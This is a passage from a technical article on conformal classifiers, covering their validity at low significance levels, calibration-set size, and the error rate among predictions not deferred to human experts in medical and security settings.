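# Conservative Validity of Conformal Classifiers at Low Significance Levels, and Deferral in High-Stakes Decisions

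## How a conformal classifier decides when to defer

Conformal prediction attaches a guaranteed error rate to the output of a predictive model. Instead of the single label a model would normally give (say, "benign"), a conformal classifier outputs a prediction set, which may hold one label, several labels or none. The user chooses in advance how often the true label may be missing from the set. This tolerated error rate is the significance level, written ε, though some authors write α or give the confidence level, 1 − ε, instead. Conformal classifiers appeal to users in medicine and security mainly because any set without exactly one label gives a reason to defer, which means passing the case to a person.

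*Conformal Prediction*, a review by Zeni, Fontana and Vantini (2020), dates the first work on the method to 1998, when Alexander Gammerman, Vladimir Vovk and Vladimir Vapnik proposed an early version. In 2002, Harris Papadopoulos and colleagues added the inductive version, which needs less computation and which most applications now use. A 2005 book by Vovk, Gammerman and Glenn Shafer set out the full theory.

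### Why some cases should go to a person

Most slides in a cervical screening programme are negative, and a specialist's time is best spent on the few that are not. Albzour and Lam (2026), in *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification*, argue that a classifier need not decide every slide and can instead clear the easy ones and refer the rest. Similarly, a malware detector that rates a file 55% benign and 45% malware will label it benign if it must choose. Yumlembam, Issac and Jacob (2025), in *Enhancing Decision-Making in Windows PE Malware Classification During Dataset Shifts*, describe how a security team could instead have an analyst take the file apart, run it in an isolated environment, or quarantine it until someone has checked it.

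Even a very accurate model makes some errors, and its labels don't show which predictions are wrong. In *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction*, Olsson, Kartasalo and colleagues (2022) tested a cancer detector on 794 prostate biopsies. It made 14 errors, 10 of which were cancers labelled as benign. A pathologist who sees only the labels can't tell which 14 biopsies to re-examine.

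Most classifiers already output probabilities, and they can defer whenever the largest one falls below a threshold. C. K. Chow worked out the theory of such rules in 1957 and 1970. The rule is optimal if the probabilities are true, but a trained model only estimates them. Angelopoulos and Bates (2022), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, note that a neural network's probabilities are not guaranteed to be good and may be badly overfitted to the training data. The errors also tend toward overconfidence. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) cites work by Kompa and colleagues, who argue that medical image classifiers remain overconfident even after statistical correction. A correction that works at one hospital may also fail at another. *A Leakage-Aware Comparative Benchmark of Machine Learning, Deep Learning,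 and Transformer Models* (2026), on leukemia detection, warns that probabilities that are accurate on the development data may not stay accurate for an independent group of patients.

Classifiers are most overconfident far from their training data. Hechtlinger, Póczos and Wasserman (2018), in *Cautious Deep Learning*, fitted two standard classifiers to measurements of iris flowers. In regions with no flowers, the two classifiers gave different labels, each with probability near one.

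Raw probabilities often rank cases well, even when the probabilities themselves are inaccurate. *MedJev* (2026), which presents a model for medical images, reports 62.33% accuracy over all test cases and 92.67% on the 14.4% where the model was most confident. When Albzour and Lam averaged two Pap smear models, the average gap between confidence and accuracy grew from about 2.5 to 3.4 percentage points. Yet the share of cases the classifier could answer without error, taking the most confident first, rose from 18.3% to 72.8%. A probability cut-off of 0.95 does not mean that 5% of the answers will be wrong, and measuring the actual error rate requires labelled cases from outside the training data. Conformal prediction uses such cases to set the cut-off.

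### The inductive procedure

The inductive version needs a trained model, some labelled examples that the model has never seen, and a chosen ε. It has four steps.

1. Split the labelled data. Train the model on one part and keep the other part, the calibration set of n examples, out of training.
2. Give each calibration example a nonconformity score, a number for how badly its true label fits it. A common choice is one minus the model's probability for that label.
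3. Take a new case and try each possible label in turn. Compute the score the case would have if that label were true, and count the calibration scores that are at least as large. If there are k of them, the conformal p-value of the label is p = (k + 1)/(n + 1).
4. Put every label with p greater than ε into the prediction set.

Each 1 added in the formula counts the new case itself. A small p-value means that few calibration examples fit their true labels as badly as the new case fits the label being tested. It is not the probability that the label is correct, and the p-values of the different labels need not add up to one. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2018) gives the same formula for conformity scores, where low values mark a bad fit, so the inequality there points the other way. Other authors obtain the same sets without p-values. They sort the calibration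 scores in ascending order, take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, as a cut-off, and keep every label whose score does not exceed it.

For example, suppose the calibration set holds 19 tissue samples, and the model gives a new sample a probability of 0.70 for "benign" and 0.30 for "malignant". The nonconformity scores are 0.30 for "benign" and 0.70 for "malignant". Of the 19 calibration scores, 11 are at least 0.30, so "benign" has p = 12/20 = 0.60. Only one is at least 0.70, so "malignant" has p = 2/20 = 0.10.

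| Significance level ε | "Benign" (p = 0.60) | "Malignant" (p = 0.10) | Prediction set | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | kept | kept | {benign, malignant} | deferred |
| 0.20 | kept | dropped | {benign} | "benign" accepted |
| 0.65 | dropped | dropped | empty | deferred |

The model and the sample are the same in every row, so the outcome depends only on the error rate the user will tolerate. The classifier gives an answer if the user accepts one error in five (ε = 0.20), but refers the case if the user accepts only one in twenty (ε = 0.05). The prediction set changes only at ε = 0.10 and ε = 0.60, which are the two p-values.

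The example also shows why low significance levels require many calibration cases. With 19 calibration cases, the smallest possible p-value is 1/20, so at any ε below 0.05 the classifier can't exclude any label and defers every case to a person. At ε = 0.001, the classifier needs at least 999 calibration cases before it can exclude a label.

How useful the sets are depends on the score. Angelopoulos and Bates note that if the scores were random noise, the guarantee would still hold, but the sets would be random collections of labels. The guarantee is the conformal procedure's distinctive advantage over a probability threshold. There is no reason to expect a score of one minus the model's probability to pick better cases for deferral than a well-chosen threshold would, because it keeps the model's own ranking of cases. The evidence is mixed. Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues (2020), in *Transcending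 Transcend*, report that Transcend, an earlier malware filter that used conformal p-values, clearly beat thresholds on raw probabilities. Yildirim and Skarga-Bandurova (2026), in *Class-Conditional Conformal Triage for ICAO Face-Image Compliance under Class Imbalance*, found that ordinary thresholds tuned on the calibration set did better in automatic checks of passport photographs, wrongly flagging fewer acceptable photographs at a similar rate of deferral.

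### Exchangeability and the two kinds of validity

The guarantee assumes only that the calibration examples and the new case are exchangeable, which means that every order in which they could have arrived is equally probable. Independent draws from one fixed population satisfy this assumption, but independence is not required. The model can be poor, and the data can follow any distribution. If the assumption holds, the true label's score is equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1 scores, which gives the limit on the error rate.

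Exchangeability can fail when a hospital buys a new slide scanner or malware authors rewrite their code to escape detection. The old calibration scores then no longer describe the new cases. Careless data splitting can cause a similar problem. In the passport study, 247 of the 275 people appeared in more than one category of faulty photograph. Yildirim and Skarga-Bandurova assigned people, rather than photographs, to the training, calibration and test sets, because having the same face in both calibration and test data would have made the results look better than they were.

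A conformal classifier makes an error when its prediction set omits the true label. Zeni and colleagues call a predictor exactly valid if its error probability equals the significance level ε for every ε, whatever the distribution of the data, and conservatively valid if its error probability never exceeds ε. A user who works only with a limited range of levels, such as those below 0.10, needs conservative validity only in that range. A predictor is invalid at any level where its error probability exceeds ε.

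The inductive procedure above is conservatively valid under exchangeability, as Vovk shows. It is not exactly valid because p-values change in steps. With 19 calibration cases and no tied scores, the procedure excludes the true label at ε = 0.07 only if the label's p-value is 1/20. This happens 5% of the time, so the error probability is 0.05 rather than 0.07. A variant with smoothed p-values is exactly valid because it breaks ties at random, including the new case's tie with itself. With a large calibration set, the steps are so small that the difference seldom matters.

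Both standards describe an average over all cases. Vovk gives the example of a predictor with a 5% error rate that is wrong for 10% of men and no women. Computing the p-values separately for each class or group, known as class-conditional or Mondrian calibration, extends the guarantee to each of them. The average also includes deferred cases, so the error rate among the labels a user accepts can be higher than ε.

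### What multiple and empty sets mean

With two classes, a conformal classifier outputs a single label, both labels, or an empty set. Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, accept the single labels and reject the other two outputs. A set with both labels is never wrong, but it doesn't help the user choose between them. An empty set is always an error because it cannot contain the true label.

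A multiple set signals that the case is ambiguous, because more than one label fits it tolerably well at the chosen level. An empty set suggests that the case is unusual, because every label fits it worse than nearly all the calibration examples fitted theirs. Olsson and colleagues read an empty set as a sign that a biopsy differs greatly from the training data. Barbero and colleagues look at the largest p-value directly. If even that is very low, they treat the program as a likely product of changed malware and quarantine it for expert analysis. Knowing the reason for deferral may help the person who receives the case, but the immediate action is usually the same. In the passport study, both outcomes lead to a new photograph.

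An empty set can indicate an ambiguous input rather than a novel one. Hechtlinger and colleagues point out that if the score comes from the model's probabilities, empty sets appear first for the cases where those probabilities are most evenly split. With two classes and a shared calibration set, the two scores add up to one, so a cut-off below 0.5 can never admit both labels, and a cut-off above 0.5 always admits at least one. At any given ε, the classifier can therefore produce double sets or empty sets, but not a mixture. The tissue sample above is ordinary, and its set is empty at ε = 0.65 only because the user has asked for a very high error rate. To make empty sets track novelty, Hechtlinger and colleagues based their score on how common similar inputs are within each class.

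An unusual case may also get a single label and so not be deferred. *Catching Disguised Transients with ASTRANet* (2026) applies a probability-based score to the spectra of short-lived astronomical events such as exploding stars. At ε = 0.10, 77.5% of the spectra from outside the training distribution still received a single label, compared with 89% of those from within it. Empty sets became common only at ε = 0.20, when 40% of the spectra from outside the distribution received one.

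### The levels people use for decisions

Most published applications set ε between 0.001 and about 0.10. Olsson and colleagues chose 0.001 for cancer detection because a missed cancer is so harmful. At that level, errors fell from 14 to 1, but 175 biopsies (22%) received both labels and would go to a pathologist. Their calibration set held 837 biopsies, too few for the standard formula to exclude any label at 0.001, so they must have computed their p-values slightly differently. The passport study used 0.10.

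Parakkal Sreenivasan, Vaivade and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal prediction enables disease course prediction and allows individualized diagnostic uncertainty*, chose a significance level (ε) of 0.07 for telling two stages of multiple sclerosis apart because it gave the most correct single labels. Across 28,323 hospital visits, 92.1% of the prediction sets contained only the correct label, 7.3% only the wrong one, and 0.5% both. None were empty. A level chosen this way is close to the model's own error rate and defers almost nobody. If the aim is to catch errors, ε has to be lower.

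No formula determines the significance level. *CPSign*, a paper on conformal software for chemistry, leaves the choice to knowledge of the field. Levels outside the usual range are sometimes sensible. For example, Olsson and colleagues used 0.20 and 0.33 for grading the severity of prostate cancers, which experts often disagree about.

Hardly anyone has a use for ε = 0.7, because it would mean accepting sets that miss the truth seven times in ten. An accurate classifier can reach such an error rate only by returning empty sets for most cases, including easy ones. Whether the real error rate there is 0.6 or 0.8 changes no decision, but at ε = 0.01 the real error rate determines how many wrong diagnoses go unnoticed. Vovk writes of being mainly interested in small ε, and Linusson, Norinder and colleagues (2017), in *on the calibration of aggregated conformal predictors*, call the small values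 the interesting ones. At such low levels, an error rate above ε lets through more mistakes than the user agreed to, while one below ε makes the sets larger than necessary and sends more cases to people.

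## What is proved about the error rate at low significance levels

The proof that an inductive conformal classifier is conservatively valid is short and assumes nothing about the model. When no scores are tied, it also gives the exact error probability at every ε, which can be far below ε at low significance levels. However, the proof averages over all the calibration sets a user might have drawn, and most users draw only one. With that one set, the true error rate may well exceed ε, and users need a stricter cut-off to make that unlikely.

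### The rank argument

Whether a prediction set is an error depends only on the true label's p-value, while the scores of the wrong labels affect only the size of the set. The proof therefore needs only the n calibration scores and the new case's score under its true label.

Suppose no two of these scores are equal, and rank them from largest (the worst fit) to smallest. If the new case has rank R, then R − 1 calibration scores are larger than its own, and the true label's p-value is R/(n + 1). Under exchangeability, the new case has probability 1/(n + 1) of taking each of the n + 1 ranks.

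The classifier omits the true label when R/(n + 1) ≤ ε, which means R ≤ ε(n + 1). Since R is a whole number, this happens for the ranks from 1 up to l, where l is ε(n + 1) rounded down. Adding up these l equally probable ranks gives

error probability = l/(n + 1), with l = ⌊ε(n + 1)⌋.

Because l is never larger than ε(n + 1), the error probability never exceeds ε. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) proves the same formula for coverage, the probability that the set contains the true label. A graph of the error probability against ε is a staircase that rises by 1/(n + 1) at each step. It touches the diagonal where ε(n + 1) is a whole number and lies below it everywhere else.

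The same l sets the cut-off, which is the l-th largest calibration score. For n = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, l is 10, so the cut-off is the tenth-largest score.

The 1s in the p-value formula are essential at low significance levels. Without them, the p-value would be k/n, the share of calibration scores at least as large as the new one. A label that fitted worse than every calibration example would have a p-value of zero, and the classifier would exclude it at any ε. This happens to the true label with probability 1/(n + 1). With 99 calibration cases, the error probability would therefore be at least 1%, even if the user had asked for 0.1%. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates note that statisticians commonly omitted the same 1 from permutation tests until Phipson and Smyth pointed out in 2010 that this can badly inflate the rate of false positives in small samples.

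Ties lower the error probability further, because the p-value counts every calibration score at least as large as the new one. A tie can therefore only raise the p-value and make the label harder to exclude. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates show that the error probability falls below l/(n + 1) by at most the probability that the new case's score ties with a calibration score.

At low ε, only ties among the largest nonconformity scores matter. An overconfident neural network can produce such ties by giving true labels probabilities so small that the computer rounds their scores to exactly 1. With n = 999 and ε = 0.01, ten calibration examples with a score of 1 are enough to put the cut-off at 1. No label can score higher than 1, so the classifier then returns every label for every case.

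### Smoothed p-values and random decisions

Smoothing makes the error probability exactly ε. In the version that Zeni and colleagues describe, the classifier draws a random number τ between 0 and 1 and counts each tie as τ instead of 1. If the new case ties only with itself, the true label's p-value becomes (R − 1 + τ)/(n + 1). Because R is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to n + 1 and τ fills the gaps between them, the p-value is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so it is at or below ε with probability ε.

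Someone acting on the output may not want this exactness. With n = 50 and ε = 0.05, ε(n + 1) is 2.55. The smoothed classifier always drops a label whose score would rank first or second, and it drops a label ranked third only if τ is at most 0.55. One run can therefore clear a slide that another run sends to a pathologist. A hospital would struggle to defend a missed cancer that depended on a random number. Staff could also rerun the classifier until it gave a single label, which would void the guarantee. Using one draw of τ for every case makes the decisions repeatable, but the error probability is then either 2/51 or 3/51, depending on the draw.

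Smoothing can't make up for missing data either. With nine calibration cases and ε = 0.01, a smoothed classifier drops a label that fits worse than all nine only one time in ten. Its error probability is exactly 1%, but which cases get an answer depends on chance. The unsmoothed version keeps every label and defers every case, which more accurately reflects how little data there is.

### Why the slack matters most at low levels

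The gap between ε and the error probability is always less than 1/(n + 1). This gap is negligible at ε = 0.5, but at ε = 0.01 it can equal the entire tolerated error rate.

| Calibration cases (n) | ε | ε(n + 1) | Error probability without ties | Share of ε left unused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.50 | 25.5 | 25/51 = 49.0% | 2% |
| 50 | 0.05 | 2.55 | 2/51 = 3.9% | 22% |
| 150 | 0.01 | 1.51 | 1/151 = 0.66% | 34% |
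| 98 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0 | 100% |
| 99 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1/100 = 1% | none |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 10.01 | 10/1,001 = 1.0% | 0.1% |

With 98 calibration cases and ε = 0.01, every prediction set holds every label, so the classifier never makes an error and is conservatively valid but useless. One more calibration case raises the error probability to exactly 1% and lets the classifier exclude labels. Similarly, going from 198 to 199 cases raises the error probability from 0.50% to 1%. With n calibration cases, and l equal to ε(n + 1) rounded down, the unused share of ε is always less than 1/(l + 1), so it is under a tenth once l reaches 10. A user with a small calibration set can avoid leaving any of ε unused by choosing n so that ε(n + 1) is a whole number.

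The classifier needs at least 1/ε − 1 calibration cases to exclude any label, which is 99 for ε = 0.01 and 999 for ε = 0.001. With exactly that many, the cut-off is the largest calibration score, so a single example sets it for every later case. If an expert mislabelled that example and the model was confident of the correct label, the cut-off will be close to 1 and the classifier will defer almost every case.

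With class-conditional calibration, the minimum applies to each class separately. If 1% of samples are malignant, getting 99 malignant examples takes about 9,900 samples, and getting 999 takes about 99,900. A classifier with too few malignant examples can't exclude "malignant" from any set, so it can never give "benign" as the only label for a benign sample. Vovk points out that users may want different significance levels for different kinds of case. Raising ε to 0.05 for the rare class would cut its minimum to 19 examples, but errors on the rare class are often the most harmful.

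### The average and the single calibration set

In the rank argument, the calibration set and the new case are a single random draw, so the error probability is an average over many calibrations, each followed by a new case. Colombo (2026) notes in *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* that in practice users calibrate a model once and then apply it to new cases. If a hundred hospitals each drew their own calibration set from the same population, their true error rates would be expected to average ε or less. Some hospitals would have higher rates, and each would keep its rate until it recalibrated.

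Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* that medical users misread the guarantee because it is an average over calibration sets. It holds for calibration sets of any size, which suggests that a small one is enough. But a user can rely on the average only by recalibrating often with fresh data, which Kladny and colleagues consider infeasible in clinics.

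How far a single calibration can stray has an exact answer. Once the user has drawn the calibration set, the cut-off is a fixed number, and the true error rate is the share of all future cases whose true labels score above it. Now replace each calibration score by the share of future cases that would score higher. If the scores have a continuous distribution, these n shares behave like independent random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the model or the data. The l-th largest score has the l-th smallest share, and a textbook result gives the distribution of that share:

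true error rate ~ Beta(l, n + 1 − l), with l = ⌊ε(n + 1)⌋.

Across calibration sets, the true error rate has mean l/(n + 1), the same value that the rank argument gives, and variance l(n + 1 − l)/((n + 1)²(n + 2)). For n = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, the standard deviation is about 0.3 percentage points. Nine calibrations out of ten give a true error rate between roughly 0.5% and 1.6%, and a user who calibrates once has about a 46% chance of a rate above the chosen 1%.

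The standard deviation of the true error rate across calibrations is about 1/√l times the mean. With 1,000 calibration cases, it is about a tenth of the tolerated rate at ε = 0.10 but almost a third at ε = 0.01. At the minimum calibration size, where l = 1, it is about as large as the mean. For example, a classifier with 999 calibration cases and ε = 0.001 has a true error rate above 0.1% in 37% of calibrations and above 0.3% in 5%. Meeting the minimum size is enough to get single labels, but it leaves the true error rate very uncertain.

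Experiments agree closely with the formula. Kladny and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish nine types of tissue in colon images and calibrated it many times at ε = 0.10. With ten images per calibration set, the error rate exceeded 15% in 19% of the calibrations, and the Beta distribution predicts just under 20%. Error rates above 15% disappeared only when each set had 200 images.

In *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025) simulated 10,000 calibrations of a regression model with 100 cases each, also at ε = 0.10. About 46% of the calibrations had an error rate above 10%, and about 10% had one above 14%. The risk of exceeding ε by a given proportion is nearly the same with 1,000 cases at ε = 0.01, because l is 10 in both settings. A user who lowers ε tenfold needs ten times as many calibration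 cases to keep the same relative precision.

The Beta distribution requires independent draws from one population, which is a stronger assumption than exchangeability. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) uses the Beta distribution as the benchmark for measuring how far other kinds of data depart from the independent case. Tied scores are less of a problem because, according to *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022), they can only shift the distribution toward lower error rates.

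The result is also specific to the inductive method. In 2022, *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* reported that no comparable finite-sample guarantee was known for other distribution-free methods. Neither the staircase formula nor the Beta distribution holds for averaged predictors, which combine the p-values of several conformal predictors.

### A stricter cut-off for one calibration set

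A user who wants the true error rate itself, not just its average, to stay below a limit can lower the nominal level until the risk of exceeding the limit is small enough. Vovk derived the condition for this in 2012. Suppose the limit is 1%, and a case is hard if its true label's score is among the worst-fitting 1% of the population. The true error rate exceeds 1% when the calibration set contains fewer than l hard cases, because the l-th largest score then belongs to an easier case and the cut-off is too low. The number of hard cases in the calibration set follows a binomial distribution with n trials and probability 0.01, so the risk of exceeding the limit is the probability that this number is at most l − 1.

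For 1,000 calibration cases, the risk falls quickly as the cut-off moves up toward the largest score:

| Calibration score used as the cut-off | Average error rate | Chance that the true error rate exceeds 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10th largest (standard for ε = 0.01) | 1.0% | 46% |
| 8th largest | 0.8% | 22% |
| 6th largest | 0.6% | 6.6% |
| 5th largest | 0.5% | 2.9% |

To be at least 95% confident that the true error rate is no more than 1%, the user has to take the fifth-largest score, which amounts to running the ordinary procedure at a nominal level of about 0.5%. This produces larger sets and more deferrals, because the classifier now makes, on average, only half the errors the user would have accepted. The effect shrinks as the calibration set grows. With 10,000 cases, the 84th-largest score is enough, and the nominal level rises to about 0.84%.

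The minimum calibration size rises too. If the calibration set contains no hard cases, even its largest score is too low a cut-off. For a limit of 1%, this happens with probability 0.99ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at n = 299. For a limit of 0.1%, the minimum is 2,995. These sizes are about three times those that the average guarantee requires, and with class-conditional calibration they again apply to each class. Kladny and colleagues object that guarantees for a single calibration set are useful only when the set is very large. The objection is reasonable at low levels, since many hospitals could not collect 2,995 examples of a rare cancer.

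Vovk also gives a simpler bound, which adds √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) to ε, where n is the number of calibration cases and δ is the accepted risk of exceeding the limit. The added term doesn't shrink with ε, so the bound is very loose at low levels. For n = 1,000, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, it guarantees only that the true error rate is below 4.9%. Guaranteeing 1% this way would take more than about 15,000 calibration cases, because with fewer the added term alone exceeds 1%. Duchi (2025), in *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction*, proves a bound whose main term shrinks with ε, in proportion to √(ε(1 − ε)/n). It gives 2.3% in the same example, and the binomial calculation gives 1.6%. Duchi's formula is useful for seeing how the uncertainty scales, but a user setting a cut-off should use the binomial calculation, which any statistical package can do.

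Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues recently made the correction easier to apply. The user chooses a maximum error rate and a confidence level, and their method searches the Beta distribution for the matching cut-off. For continuous scores, this guarantee is equivalent to Vovk's binomial condition, although they present it as new. Their main practical contribution is open software that works with common conformal prediction libraries.

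*Conformal Tradeoffs* (Zwart, 2026) applies the same idea to two-class classifiers that defer. The user sets a maximum error rate and a confidence for each class, and the method picks the least conservative cut-off that meets both. Zwart then fixes the cut-offs and measures the deferral rate on a separate set of labelled cases, since the guarantee doesn't determine how often the classifier defers.

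Even the corrected cut-off limits only the average error rate over future cases. Vovk proves that a stronger guarantee, an error probability below ε for every possible input, is impossible in any useful form without assumptions about the data. If inputs vary continuously, a classifier with this guarantee must include each label, right or wrong, in its prediction set with probability at least 1 − ε for almost every input. At ε = 0.01, its sets would contain at least 99% of all the labels on average.

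Colombo uses Markov's inequality to derive a weaker limit from the average error rate. If the average is at most ε, at most a fraction δ of cases can have an error probability above ε/δ. At ε = 0.01, at most 10% of cases can have an error probability above 10%, and at most 2% can have one above 50%. A low ε therefore limits how many cases can be very unreliable, but it can't be used to tell which cases those are.

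### Levels too low for the calibration set

Some users need a significance level below 1/(n + 1), as in the prostate study at 99.9% confidence. The required cut-off then lies beyond the largest calibration score. Pasche, Lam and Engelke (2025), in *Extreme Conformal Prediction*, estimate the cut-off by extrapolation in four steps. They work on flood forecasting, where the output is a range of river flows instead of a set of labels.

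1. Choose a high threshold u among the calibration scores. In their simulations, 5% of the scores lie above it.
2. Fit a generalized Pareto distribution to the scores above u. This is a standard family of curves for the tails of distributions. It approximates the probability that a score exceeds s as P(S > u) × (1 + ξ(s − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ), where σ sets the scale of the tail and ξ its shape.
3. Use the fitted curve to estimate the score that only a tiny share of future cases, such as ε/2, would exceed.
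4. Compute a confidence interval for that score and take its upper end as the cut-off.

The last step guards against a poor fit. If the interval misses the correct score with probability at most ε/2, and at most a fraction ε/2 of future cases exceed that score, the total error probability is at most ε.

The argument works only if the interval has its intended coverage. That requires the tail to follow a generalized Pareto distribution closely enough, and the supporting theory holds only in the limit as the calibration set grows. Pasche and colleagues acknowledge that their method lacks the finite-sample guarantee of ordinary conformal prediction. They consider this unavoidable because nobody can bound a quantile beyond the range of the data without further assumptions about the distribution. A later review, *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026), likewise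 describes the method's coverage as only asymptotic, under certain assumptions.

In simulations with 1,000 to 10,000 calibration cases and ε between 0.001 and 0.00001, taking the cut-off directly from the fitted curve often gave too many errors, especially with small calibration sets. The most cautious type of interval kept the average error rate at or below ε in almost every setting, but computing it caused numerical problems in up to 85% of runs at the hardest setting, with 1,000 cases and ε = 0.00001.

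Pasche and colleagues also tested the method on the river Aare in Bern, with ten years of daily data for calibration and 38 years for testing. It met the target at every level above 95% confidence, including ε = 0.0001, where the ordinary method gave infinite intervals. The evidence at ε = 0.0001 is limited, however, because an error rate of 0.0001 would put an average of only 1.4 days above the interval in 38 years. If the days were independent, a method with twice that error rate would still have nearly a one-in-four chance of at most one such day.

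Applying the method to a classifier would raise a further problem, because an extrapolated cut-off depends on the values of the scores as well as their order. Ordinary conformal sets depend only on the order, as Zeni and colleagues note, so one minus the model's probability and the negative logarithm of that probability give identical sets. With an extrapolated cut-off, the two scores could give different sets. If the score is one minus the probability, an extrapolated cut-off of 1 or more would return every label, just as the standard procedure does. A user with 300 calibration cases who needs ε = 0.001 therefore has to trust a fitted tail, collect more labelled cases, or let people decide every case.

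## The error rate among predictions that are not deferred

Someone who acts on single-label predictions and defers the rest needs to know the accepted error rate, the share of wrong labels among the cases kept. Because ε limits errors over all cases, this rate is usually higher than ε and can be many times higher. *Confidence on the Focal* (Jin and Ren, 2024) gives an example from drug discovery. Jin and Emmanuel Candès found that, at ε = 0.01, more than 30% of the prediction sets containing only the label "active" were wrong.

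This doesn't contradict the guarantee. If the classifier was valid, wrong "active" sets made up at most 1% of all compounds, so "active" sets of any kind made up at most about 3.3%. The errors that the guarantee allows were concentrated in the small group of compounds that a chemist would pursue.

### From ε to the accepted error rate

With two classes, an exact formula links the two rates. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues derive it by splitting the error probability according to the size of the prediction set:

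P(error) = P(error | empty) × P(empty) + P(error | single) × P(single) + P(error | double) × P(double).

The first conditional probability is 1, because an empty set is always an error, and the third is 0, because a double set never is. For an exactly valid predictor, the left side equals ε, which leaves

ε = P(empty) + P(error | single) × P(single).

Solving for the remaining conditional probability gives

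accepted error rate = (ε − P(empty)) / P(single).

A double set contains both labels and so is never an error, which means that deferring it leaves the same number of errors among fewer predictions. Deferring an empty set removes an error, so P(empty) is subtracted from the numerator.

Suppose a classifier processes 1,000 cases at ε = 0.05 and returns 400 single sets, 600 double sets and no empty sets. We expect about 50 errors, all of which must be among the 400 single sets, the accepted cases. The accepted error rate is therefore about 12.5%, although the user asked for 5%. If the same classifier returned 80 empty and 920 single sets at ε = 0.20, the empty sets would account for 80 of the 200 expected errors. The other 120 would be among the single sets, for an accepted error rate of 13.0%.

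With three or more classes, a set of several labels can also exclude the true label, so some errors occur in sets that the user defers anyway. The formula then gives an upper bound. The simpler ratio ε/P(single) is also an upper bound, because wrong single-label sets can't be more common than all errors combined.

Under conservative validity, the equation also gives an upper bound, because the real error rate may be below ε. The table shows how much this matters in the example without empty sets.

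| ε | Real error rate | Errors in 1,000 cases | Single sets | Accepted error rate | Rate calculated from ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5% | 50 | 400 | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| 0.05 | 2% | 20 | 400 | 5.0% | 12.5% |
| 0.05 | 7% | 70 | 400 | 17.5% | 12.5% |
| 0.01 | 1% | 10 | 150 | 6.7% | 6.7% |

### Estimating the rate without labels

A user can estimate the accepted error rate before anyone labels the new cases. If n cases produce e empty sets and s single-label sets, the estimate is (nε − e)/s. As n grows, e/n and s/n approach the probabilities of an empty set and a single-label set.

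For a conservative predictor, the estimate is too high by the difference between ε and the real error rate, divided by P(single). In the example, a real error rate of 2% makes the estimate 7.5 percentage points too high. A user who relies on it may defer more cases than necessary but will not underestimate the error rate among accepted predictions. For an invalid predictor, the estimate is too low, and dividing by P(single) widens the gap. In the same example, a real error rate two percentage points above ε puts the accepted error rate five points above the estimate. Small violations of validity at low significance levels therefore matter a great deal to anyone who defers most cases.

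Chance adds to the uncertainty even when the predictor is exactly valid. In 1,000 independent cases with a 5% error rate, the number of errors has a standard deviation of about 7, which is 1.7 percentage points of the accepted error rate when 40% of predictions are accepted. The calibration set contributes about as much. With 1,000 calibration cases, the true error rate varies between calibrations with a standard deviation of 0.7 points, or about 1.7 points after dividing by the accepted fraction of 0.4.

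Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues point out that earlier work on inductive classifiers ignored the effect of using one fixed calibration set. They correct for this by running the classifier at a significance level lower than ε. The reduction is √(ln(1/δ)/(2h)) for h calibration cases, which is the margin in the simpler of Vovk's two bounds. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error rate among predictions that are not deferred is then at most (ε − P(empty))/P(single), where P(empty) and P(single) are the probabilities of empty and single-label prediction sets at the lower level.

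The published formula uses the lower significance level in the numerator too, which doesn't follow from the premise and makes the bound much too low. With h = 1,000, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, the lower level is about 0.011. If 160 of 1,000 cases get single-label prediction sets at that level, the correct bound is 0.05/0.16, or 31%, while the published formula gives 7%.

Vovk's binomial calculation lowers the level only to about 0.039. If 350 cases in 1,000 then get single sets, the bound is 14.3%.

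For groups that can be identified from the input, such as men and women, the user can count the empty and single-label sets in each group and apply the estimator to each group separately. This doesn't work for the true classes, because nobody knows which class the unlabelled cases belong to. Class-conditional calibration doesn't solve this, since it doesn't show how many cases of each class received a single label.

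### What a lower ε gains

In the table, lowering ε from 0.05 to 0.01 cuts the expected errors from 50 to 10. The accepted error rate falls only from 12.5% to 6.7%, because the number of single sets also drops, from 400 to 150. People have to decide 250 more cases, 210 of which the classifier would have labelled correctly.

The gain depends on which additional cases the classifier defers. Here, 40 of the 250 newly deferred cases (16%) would have been errors, so deferring them lowers the error rate among accepted cases. That rate would rise if the newly deferred cases were wrong less often than the ones still accepted. For example, if only 50 single sets remained at ε = 0.005, the five expected errors would bring the rate back up to 10%. This can happen when some of the model's most confident answers are wrong.

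An error-reject curve shows the whole trade-off by plotting the accepted error rate against the share of cases deferred as ε varies. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues drew such curves for three public datasets:

| Data | Examples | Method | Training cases | Calibration cases | Test cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biodegradable chemicals | 1,055 | Full conformal prediction, nearest neighbour | 100 | none separate | 200 |
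| Spam email | 4,601 | Inductive, random forest | 500 | 500 | 100 |
| California housing | 20,640 | Inductive, random forest, retrained after each batch | 200, plus 100 per batch | 300 | 100 per batch |

The experiments used 100 reshuffles of the chemical data and 1,000 of the spam data. The predictions for the chemicals came from full conformal prediction, which compares each new case with the training examples themselves and so needs no separate calibration set.

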